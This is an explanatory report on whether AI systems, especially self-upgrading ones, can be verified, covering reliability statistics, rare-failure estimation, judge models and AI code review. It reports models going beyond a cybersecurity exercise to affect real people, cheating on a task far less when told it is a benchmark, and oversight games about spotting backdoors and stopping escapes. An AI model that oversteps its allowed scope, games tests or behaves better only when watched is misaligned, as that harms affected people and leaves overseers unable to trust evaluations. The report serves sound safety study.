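Civil aviation has long aimed for less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) asked how long it would take to confirm reliability of that order by testing. They considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which means it runs for about ten billion hours between failures. If they tested one copy, the first failure would take 1.14 million years to appear on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would take 114 years, and Butler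 and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

They also considered whether fixing bugs along the way would help. In one experiment, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, that time would range from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

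Butler and Finelli did find an exception for systems that receive few inputs and are quick to test. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough. But they warned that systems that receive few inputs usually do more work on each one, and that someone has to check whether each answer was right. An AI's gate may judge only a few upgrades a month, but testing it this way would mean preparing an enormous number of upgrades whose quality is already known.

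### What earlier evidence can add

Engineers rarely know nothing about a system before they test it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used Bayesian statistics, which combines prior beliefs with new observations, to work out how much that knowledge helps. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the probability that a program which has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours is

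t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program therefore has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. An observer can give it a 50% chance of lasting another billion hours only after watching it run for a billion hours without a failure.

Prior knowledge can raise these odds, but then the confidence comes almost entirely from that knowledge, not from the testing. If an engineer already gives a program even odds of running for a million hours without failure, 1,000 hours of successful testing raises that figure only to 1,001,000 hours in the simplest version of the formula. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that anyone who claims a million hours after testing for a thousand must essentially have believed that figure before testing.

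They doubted that such strong beliefs could be justified. A developer's past successes add little, because after n successes in n projects the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that probability is 11/12, and even this assumes the new project resembles the old ones. Combining a good record with a long test helps only somewhat. They expected that proofs might eventually give nearly complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, though in 1993 they knew of no such problem.

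A small doubt about an expert's judgement can also greatly raise the estimated chance of failure. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines how to turn such partial confidence into a cautious estimate. If an expert is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in a million uses, the remaining 1% could in principle be a system that always fails. The cautious estimate of the chance that the next use fails is then about 1%, ten thousand times the expert's figure. A short test would rule out a system that always fails, but ruling out one that fails once in 100,000 uses would take a long test.

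Littlewood and Strigini advised designing the surrounding system so that no single program has to be that reliable. Under British guidelines for nuclear plants at the time, nobody could assume that safety software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands, a level that about 30,000 tests without a failure can support. Any further reliability had to come from separate safety mechanisms.

Two mechanisms that each fail once in 10,000 times would fail together once in 100 million if their failures were independent. But separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Suppose 1% of inputs are difficult, and each program fails on 1% of those and on nothing else. Each still fails once in 10,000 times, but they fail together once in a million, a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent. An AI checked by a copy of itself would probably do worse still.

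*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that a later international safety standard, IEC 61508, highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of software, although the standard acknowledges that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate extreme reliability.

### How upgrades weaken old evidence

Test results describe only the version tested. Littlewood and Strigini noted that a bug fix can introduce a worse fault, and that running the new version for a long time seems to be the only way to be confident that it hasn't. An engineer who replaces the sorting routine in an ordinary program can at least argue that the change doesn't affect the rest. That argument is much harder to make for a neural network, because further training can change every weight.

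Frequent upgrades therefore limit what anyone can learn from use. If a system upgrades itself after every million tasks, the record of any one version cannot show that its failure rate is below three in a million. Upgrading twice as often halves the evidence about each version.

Developers rely on such records. In a March 2026 review of the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users or developer, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was very low. METR said its confidence rested partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. No such evidence is available for a gate's decision on an upgrade. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues partly from experience with the company's earlier models, and lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

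### When use differs from the tests

A failure rate depends on both the system and its environment. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access and without some of the model's usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and affected real people and organisations.

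Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much larger search, a scan of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, for cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. The scan found four, or less than one per 100 million transcripts. All four came from exercises run by one outside partner, in which a configuration error had connected a supposedly isolated simulation to the internet. This rate can't be compared directly with the earlier one because they concern different models and different kinds of incident. The low rate is also weak evidence about what happens when a model with a hacking task gets an internet connection, because nearly all the transcripts came from other situations.

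The search also showed how failures can go unnoticed. An earlier scan of 141,000 transcripts, which used an AI agent to find the relevant ones, missed a set that included the fourth incident.

### When the system suspects a test

An AI model, unlike an aircraft controller, might recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result. If it does, its test results may not apply to real use at all.

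Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of its automated behavioural tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, evidence from inside the model indicated that it was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. The figure for three earlier Claude models was 32% to 36%. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated (凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

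A model that considers whether it is in a test may not conclude that it is, and even if it does, it may behave as usual. cheema complains that Anthropic published the frequency of such suspicions but hardly any estimate of their effect. A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the result very tentative, and the comparison covers only one environment.

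By the rule of three, three million clean tests put an upper bound of one in a million on a model's failure rate. Suppose, pessimistically, that the model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, and that it does so in 96% of tests. Only 120,000 of the three million tests would then be informative, and the bound would rise to one in 40,000. Even that bound would hold only if the other 4% of tests resembled real use. If the model suspected every test, no number of tests could bound its failure rate in real use.

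This makes good results hard to interpret. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have noticed they were being tested.

METR raised a broader version of this doubt in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited rather than because the safeguards or training had worked. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly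 light and based only on the company's internal report, but examples in that report that were missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

Passing a test is evidence that a system is safe only to the extent that an unsafe system would have been less likely to pass. If safe and unsafe systems pass equally often, a pass doesn't change the probability that the system is safe.

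### Getting more out of each test

The rule of three uses only whether the system passed each test. With language models, testers can often also measure how close the system came to failing. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so a tester can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in a particular harmful sentence to get the chance that a prompt will produce it, even if that chance is one in 100 million.

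In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) use such probabilities to predict failures before they happen. They measure these probabilities for a modest number of prompts, then extrapolate from the riskiest few using extreme-value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood.

| Number of prompts | Chance of failure on the riskiest prompt | Source |
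|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | forecast |

Each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the number of zeros halves. The method converts each probability p to −ln(−ln p), which turns this pattern into a straight line that the tester can extend. Jones and colleagues reported useful forecasts across up to a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts.

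The forecast depends on the line staying straight and on later prompts coming from the same mix as the tested ones. A fault that only one exact password triggers would produce no near misses, so the method would not predict it.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often a small model would choose a particular token when that choice was too rare to show up in a random sample. One of their methods uses the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. The method records these activations for ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. A thousand inputs then give a million combinations, some of which may produce the rare token.

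Their other approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the token more likely, then corrects the estimate for testing those inputs more often than they occur in real use. For example, if a tester makes failing inputs 1,000 times as common as in real use and sees 30 failures in 10,000 tests, the estimated real rate is three in a million. Averaged over eight kinds of input in two small models, the best versions of importance sampling had errors of about 2.2 and 3.2, compared with 3.8 and 4.9 for the recombination method and 6.5 and 6.9 for a fixed guess.

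Both approaches have since shown weaknesses. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), importance sampling often finds no triggering input for the rarest outputs and so estimates their probability as zero. It also requires the exact probability of every input, which nobody knows for inputs from real users. Recombination tends to overestimate the probability of rare events because it treats the two parts as independent when they are only uncorrelated.

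The 2026 paper proposes working in stages. Suppose a tester can score how close each input comes to causing a failure. The tester first finds the score that one input in ten reaches, then generates new inputs above that score and finds the level that one in ten of those reaches. After nine stages, the probability that a random input reaches the latest level is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. At 1,000 inputs a stage, that takes 9,000 inputs instead of billions. Like extrapolation, this works only if the score actually rises as inputs get closer to causing a failure.

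Adversarial search looks for failures but doesn't necessarily estimate how common they are. In 2018 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues applied it to simulated driving and a simulated walking body. Because a well-trained agent fails too rarely to provide many examples, they used the failures of earlier, weaker versions to learn which situations to test. They then corrected for this choice of situations, as in importance sampling, and estimated failure rates in minutes to hours rather than days. The method suits a self-improving system, which has many earlier versions to learn from, provided the new version still has trouble in the same situations and the upgrade hasn't introduced a new kind of fault.

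### Does a more capable tester narrow the gap?

A more capable AI would help partly by running more tests. Software is easy to copy, and ten million copies running in parallel would cut Butler and Finelli's average wait for a first failure from 1.14 million years to about six weeks. But lowering the bound on the failure rate a thousandfold always takes a thousand times as many tests. If testing capacity doubles every two months, it takes about 20 months to grow that much. If people use the system a thousand times as much by then, the lower failure rate only keeps the number of failures constant.

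Understanding the code can help more than running many tests. Tests on short lists never expose the overflow fault in merge sort, but a tester who reads the code can expose it with one test, by running the line that adds two positions with both set to 1.5 billion. Attempting a proof can reveal even more. When Claude tried to prove that libraries never crash, it found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

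A clever search that finds nothing is harder to interpret than random tests that all pass, because it gives no bound on the failure rate like 3/n. One way to judge the search is to plant known faults and count how many the tester finds. If it finds 95 of 100, a search that finds nothing is fairly good evidence against faults of that kind. But the planted faults have to be as well hidden as the real ones, and a system that plants its own faults will tend to choose kinds it can already look for.

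Understanding a system also helps a tester least with neural networks, where self-improving AI may need that help most. Nobody can read a network's weights the way a programmer reads a sorting routine, so the tester has to rely more on the network's behaviour. If each version is also better than the last at recognising tests, that improvement can cancel out the tester's own.

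## Does a model's ability to judge grow as fast as its ability to produce?

When an upgrade gate has no proof to check and too few tests to run, it may have to rely on a model's judgment of whether an answer is good. Whether this keeps working as models improve depends on the generation-verification gap, which is how much better a model is at judging answers than at producing them. A model can pick its best answers out of many and learn from them if the gap is large, but it gains nothing by checking itself if there is no gap.

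### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a measurement in *Mind the Gap*. They had a model answer each question 128 times and then judge every answer, for instance by giving it a mark out of ten. They kept the answers with high marks. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the answers they kept and all the answers. If 60% of all the answers are right and 70% of the kept answers are right, the gap is ten percentage points.

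A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point this way, so Song and colleagues also calculated a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room left for improvement. In the example, the model gains 10 of a possible 40 points, or 25%. They calculated the relative gap for each question and averaged the results.

The tests used base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained further as assistants. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families and had between 0.5 and 72 billion weights. The table shows how one family did on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, when each model kept only its own answers that it had rated at least eight out of ten.

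| Qwen-1.5 model, billions of weights | Accuracy of all answers | Gap in points | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.3% | 0.0 | −0.1% |
| 1.8 | 32.8% | 1.0 | 3.1% |
| 4 | 50.2% | 2.1 | 6.9% |
| 7 | 53.2% | 1.8 | 5.5% |
| 14 | 63.9% | 1.7 | 8.0% |
| 32 | 70.3% | 1.8 | 8.4% |
| 72 | 74.6% | 2.5 | 15.0% |

From 4 billion weights upwards, the gap stays at about two points, but the relative gap roughly doubles. Song and colleagues conclude that, with a suitable way of judging, the relative gap rises by about the same amount each time the computation used in training grows tenfold. The 7-billion model is a small exception, and models trained further as assistants often didn't fit the pattern. Still, the larger base models removed a larger share of their remaining errors, so on these problems their ability to judge kept up with their ability to produce.

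On trivia questions, however, judging its own answers raised the largest Qwen-2 model's score of 41% by at most 0.3 points. Song and colleagues suggest that a model needs the same knowledge to recognise a correct fact as to produce it. On small sudoku puzzles, only a few of the largest models had a sizeable gap, but one of them solved 8.8% of the puzzles and gained 17 points. The smaller models could not reliably check a finished sudoku, although the check is easy in theory.

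### Reasoning models

Song's trend does not seem to extend to newer models that reason at length before they answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and measured much the same kind of gain. Models gained least when they judged their own answers, and better problem-solvers gained no more from doing so than weaker ones. In the two Qwen families with models to compare before and after reasoning training, the training improved problem-solving but made the models accept more of their own wrong answers.

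The gap may be small partly because some models already check their work as they answer. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of answers from Qwen3 and 73% of those from DeepSeek's models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This checking removes many of the errors a model can find, which leaves fewer for a separate check to remove. A small gap therefore doesn't prove that the model judges badly, but it does mean that asking the same model again gives a gate little new information.

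Models that produce better answers also make errors that are harder to find. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers in maths, general knowledge and reasoning. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from the small model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong ones tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

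Suppose an upgrade cuts a system's share of wrong answers from 50% to 20%, but the judge's detection rate falls from 68% to 17%. Out of every 100 answers, the number of wrong ones the judge misses goes from 16 to about 17, even though the system has become much more accurate.

Judges often solved the problem themselves and compared results, so on hard problems they rejected right answers because their own were wrong. More capable judges did better on problems of medium difficulty, but their accuracy on hard maths problems levelled off at about 65%. When a strong model produced the answers, replacing a small judge with GPT-4o, a much larger model, helped little.

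Song and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used different models to produce and to judge. The gap grew as the judge got larger and shrank as the producer got larger. A system that upgrades itself changes both, so whether the gap grows or shrinks depends on which effect is larger.

### When the producer tries to fool the judge

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) compared how fast models improve at judging and at deceiving, using games in which one model tries to deceive another. They gave each model a separate Elo rating for each skill. Elo ratings come from chess, and a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. They then compared these ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

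| Game | The judge's task | Judge's rating as general ability rises | Opponent's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | Rises on three of four question sets | Mostly flat |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | Rises faster than the opponent's | Rises |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | Rises | Mostly flat |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | Rises slightly | Rises steeply |

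An invented example shows why the difference in slopes matters. Suppose the judge gains half a point for every point of general ability, its opponent gains a full point, and they start level. After both have gained 400 points of general ability, the opponent leads by 200, and the judge's chance of winning is

1/(1 + 10^(200/400)) ≈ 24%.

In three of the four games, judging improved more than deceiving did, which supports the hopeful view. Even the code game is less alarming than its slopes suggest, because stronger opponents were no better at hiding a working fault and only wrote one that worked more often. But the games are simple, and stopping an escape in a story told by a language model is very different from stopping a real one.

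### Why a model misses its own mistakes

If a model hasn't learned that adding two large array positions can overflow, it may write a merge sort with this bug and then fail to detect it. A judge that solves the problem again can also repeat the original mistake and accept the answer because the two match.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge answers to questions about medical images. All the answers were wrong, and the models weren't told which model had written each one. After adjusting for lenient judges and for errors that fooled every judge, the study found that models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own.

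Missing knowledge is only part of the problem. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct an error in their own output even though they correct the same error when it seems to be someone else's. Claude Sonnet 4's "blind spot" rate was 41.4%. Inserting a word such as "But" or "However" after the error prompted some models to correct it, so they had the ability but had not used it.

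The evidence is less clear on whether models also favour their own answers in general. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answer higher than the other judges did. But *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own output, nine were biased against it and three showed almost no bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites work by Roytburg and colleagues that attributes about 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty on hard questions. The medical-image experiment avoids part of this difficulty by using only wrong answers, so a judge could not have preferred its own answers for being better.

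### Two checkers with the same blind spots

A second checker helps less if it fails in the same places as the first, as separately written programs tend to do. Suppose a system's work contains 1,000 errors and each of two checkers misses 10% of them. If they miss errors independently, about 10 get past both, compared with 100 if they miss the same ones.

Now suppose that 50 of the 1,000 errors are undetectable by either checker. Each checker still misses 100 errors, so it misses 50 of the other 950, or about 5.3%. If those misses are independent, both checkers miss about 3 of the 950. Together with the 50 undetectable errors, about 53 get through.

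| Number of checkers | Errors missed if independent | Errors missed with shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 53 |
| 3 | 1 | 50 |

If the checkers share blind spots, the system misses at least 50 errors no matter how many checkers it adds. Each checker performs as well on its own as in the independent case, so testing them separately wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Are models' mistakes becoming more alike?

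*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will, by chance, both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82%. If they actually match on 91%, they are halfway between chance and a perfect match, and their similarity is 0.5. The paper's measure also accounts for the models' confidence and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

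Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of those scores were deserved, because the models that most resembled a capable judge were often capable themselves. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as right, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the smaller Qwen model scored only 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

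Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. This would weaken self-verification, because each generation of checkers would add less to the one before. The evidence comes from multiple-choice tests of models that are now old, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors were more similar among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

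Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much a panel of judges loses this way. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. For k judges with an average correlation of r, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent judges:

k/(1 + (k − 1)r) = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

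Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this figure above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone. Kohli estimates that independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. But Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so when a sentence is ambiguous, an "error" the judges share may be a reasonable reading.

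If the same correlation, r = 0.39, holds for the two checkers and each misses a share m of errors, the share that both miss is m² + rm(1 − m). With m = 10%, that is 4.5%, or 45 of the 1,000 errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower average correlation, 0.21, in a panel of ten judges, which would let 29 errors through. Choosing judges from different companies hardly reduced the correlation. Using a different type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialised models built to make decisions tended to make the same errors.

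*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. This looks more encouraging, but a low overlap doesn't establish that the models err independently. Two independent judges that are each wrong on 20% of items would both be wrong on 4%, and at least one would be wrong on 36%, so their errors would overlap by about 11%. If the three models were wrong about that often, their errors coincided more than chance would predict.

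### Tasks with a mechanical check

In formal mathematics and in code with good tests, a mechanical check can take the place of a model's judgement.

In another experiment, Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on answers the models had approved themselves. Within two or three rounds, the gap fell almost to zero, whatever the model's size. The models also produced a narrower range of answers, partly because they had approved some wrong ones and settled on them. Using a larger model as the judge did not prevent this narrowing, but checking answers against the known correct ones did.

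For these tasks the evidence supports the hopeful view, because only the producer has to improve. Lu and colleagues also found that judging helped most in maths and logic puzzles, even when the judge was a model.

Much of that advantage disappears when a mathematical proof is in ordinary language. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had models judge olympiad proofs that human experts had already graded. They averaged each model's accuracy on correct proofs with its accuracy on flawed ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 87.7% and the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B scored 76.6%. If Gemini did equally well on both kinds, it would accept about 12 of every 100 flawed proofs, which is far too many for a verifier that must check thousands of upgrades.

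The smaller models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs. Sometimes a judge noticed a missing step, supplied it and then approved the proof. Naik and colleagues instead asked the judge to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair was substantial. Combining twelve judgements from varied prompts raised the small Qwen model's score from 75.5% to 85.2% on one set of proofs. Some of the difference between small and large judges therefore comes from how they are prompted.

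### Tasks without one

Facts are a partial exception to the discouraging results. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) describes experiments that taught models invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models could recognise a fact before they could produce it, and the gap usually closed as they saw the fact more often. GPT-5.4 and models from the Gemini 3 family showed a similar pattern with share prices and basketball scores. Song's trivia result is therefore not a general rule, though models are usually better at recognising a fact than producing it only while the fact is still new to them.

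Upgrades can also leave a model's judgement out of date. When Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with a new version and continued training, models gave the new answer but often still accepted the old one as correct. A system upgraded this way could answer correctly and still approve an outdated answer from another component.

For creative work, *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that the gap should be especially wide, because finding something both good and new is harder than recognising it. The argument is plausible but informal, and a judge's accuracy is hard to measure when people disagree about the right verdict. Models' explanations may not help much with checking their answers. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) found that more accurate models did not give explanations that made their answers easier to verify, and that stronger models often did worse on wrong answers.

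Without a mechanical check, the evidence suggests that a model's ability to judge falls behind its ability to produce, at least when it judges its own work. Models become better judges as their general ability improves, but the errors they have to find become subtler and may increasingly be ones they would make themselves. No study in this report has followed both abilities through a long series of upgrades, so nobody knows how fast the gap grows.

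Developers could respond by training the judge separately. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) found that a model solved 26.4% of problems with help from a trained judge with 4 billion weights and 27.4% with a trained judge with 8 billion, compared with 20.6% when an untrained 8-billion-weight model did the checking. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) says that LongCat, a Chinese reasoning model, was made to practise judging its own attempts whenever its progress stalled, and that this also made it better at producing answers. If practice in judging improves the producer too, it helps the system as a whole but doesn't necessarily put the judge further ahead.

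## Does AI code review keep up with AI-written code?

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change, known as a pull request, and decides whether it can join the main program. Many software companies now leave part of this work to AI. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and managers, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review, in which 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that the same agents wrote. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software firm StrongDM tells its agents that humans must not review the code at all.

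### How many known bugs do review agents find?

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on bugs that people had confirmed. In a "lights-off" factory, AI both writes and reviews the code. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change was added to the main program and missed the other half. To trace the missed bugs, the researchers started from a later repair, found the earlier change that had last touched the repaired lines, and used an AI model to discard cases where that change had not caused the bug. The full set contained 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects and another 800 from two private code collections at a large company. In a spot check of 40 bugs, 37 were real and possible for a reviewer to find.

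Each agent received the change and the project as it stood at the time, but was not told that there was a bug. It listed the problems it found, most serious first. Three AI judges then decided whether any of the first five matched the known bug. The table gives results for the open-source projects.

| Model | Caught, of bugs human reviewers found | Caught, of bugs they missed | Average | Average if only the first problem counts | Problems listed per change |
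|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% | 33.0% | 25% | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% | 36% | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58.3% | 39% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% | 42% | 6.3 |

Between February and July 2026, the best detection rate rose from 47.7% to 71.9%. Part of that rise came from Opus 5 reporting nearly three times as many problems as Opus 4.6, which gave it more chances to include the right one. If only the first reported problem counts, the rate rose from 36% to 42%. The benchmark doesn't count false alarms, so the extra reports could be real bugs that nobody had noticed or mistakes.

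Yang and colleagues then estimated how various factors change the odds of detection, meaning the chance of catching a bug divided by the chance of missing it. The last column of the next table applies each factor to a bug that an agent would otherwise have a 50% chance of catching.

| Factor | Odds multiplied by | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| The bug is visible in the changed lines | 2.62 | 72% |
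| The bug is severe | 1.91 | 66% |
| The change mixes more kinds of file | 0.80 | 44% |
| The change is much longer (by one standard deviation) | 0.59 | 37% |
| The change is itself a bug fix | 0.52 | 34% |
| The bug affects ease of use, not function | 0.45 | 31% |

The size of the whole project made no significant difference after controlling for the other factors. This is encouraging for the pace condition, because if review difficulty depends on the change and not on the surrounding system, a system can keep growing without becoming harder to review, as long as it grows in small steps.

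On the private code, however, detection was up to 25.5% lower than on the open-source projects. The private collections are much larger, averaging more than 100,000 source files compared with about 3,000. Only 22.8% of the private bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% of the open-source ones, and this difference explained about a fifth of the drop. The models may also have been trained on the open-source projects, but certainly not on the private code. Size could account for some of the rest of the drop, but these results can't show how much.

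Agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent most of their steps reading and searching, and ran code in only about 8%. Some relied too much on what the code's author had written. In one case from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment and the description of the change both gave the intended behaviour, which the code didn't implement. An AI that writes confident comments on its own faulty code could mislead its reviewer in the same way.

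More computing power helps, but with diminishing returns. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, caught about 36% of the bugs at its lowest reasoning effort and 57% at its highest. The highest setting cost 23 times as much but removed only a third of the misses. A newer reviewer can also miss bugs that an older one caught. When the researchers compared pairs of models, the stronger one missed bugs that the weaker one caught in up to 8.9% of cases, but in no more than 1.2% when the stronger model was Opus 5.

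Human reviewers were better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, while agents were better at noticing severe bugs and reliability faults. Opus 5 missed about a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught but found almost two thirds of those the reviewers had missed, so together they would have caught 82.1% of the bugs in the benchmark. That figure is probably too high, because the benchmark includes only bugs that a person has found, which leaves out any that people and models both overlook.

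### Why another test gave much lower scores

Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, compared five models on 150 changes and reported far worse results. They used the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of reported problems that are real, with recall, the share of real problems that the model reports:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A model needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1 score. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a precision of 48.6% and a recall of 29.3%, for an F1 of 0.365. Its F1 was 0.657 on changes of fewer than 10 lines and 0.043 on changes of more than 150 lines.

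Length alone may not explain why AI review did worse on longer changes, because the short and long samples also differed in kind. For 100 of the samples, a program had inserted a familiar type of bug into a piece of code no more than 40 lines long. The other 50 were real changes from projects such as React and Flask, and half of them had more than 117 lines. As a result, all but two of the 102 shortest samples were artificial. The 48 longer ones were all real, and only 14 of them had more than 150 lines.

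The real samples also had doubtful labels. They were bug fixes, and a program had marked the lines each fix removed or changed as the bug's location. A model that read a correct fix and found nothing wrong with it would get no credit. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that some of the marked lines may be cleanup rather than bugs. Haiku's F1 was 0.066 on their real samples but 0.364 on a separate benchmark of 50 real changes for which people had written the expected comments, so much of the drop on the real samples probably comes from the labels.

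Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by showing agents the change that introduced the bug. Their agents could also search the whole project over many steps, while Kumar's models answered a single prompt. Yang and colleagues used mostly newer and larger models, and didn't count false alarms in their score. Both studies found that longer changes are harder to review, but only Yang and colleagues separated the effect of length from the other differences, so their more moderate estimate is the better guide.

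The studies also differ on whether larger models review better. In Kumar's test, Haiku beat the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 0.343, and cost about a third as much. Haiku reported more problems, so it found more bugs but also raised more false alarms. Sonnet scored higher when serious bugs were given more weight. In Yang's test, Haiku came last of ten models, but it was the only one that ran without extended reasoning. A larger model seems to gain more when it has time and tools to investigate.

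Kumar and colleagues also conclude that combining two models doesn't help. But in their figures, the combined list contains fewer of the bugs than Haiku's list alone, which is impossible if the combination keeps every finding from both models.

### Models that reject correct code

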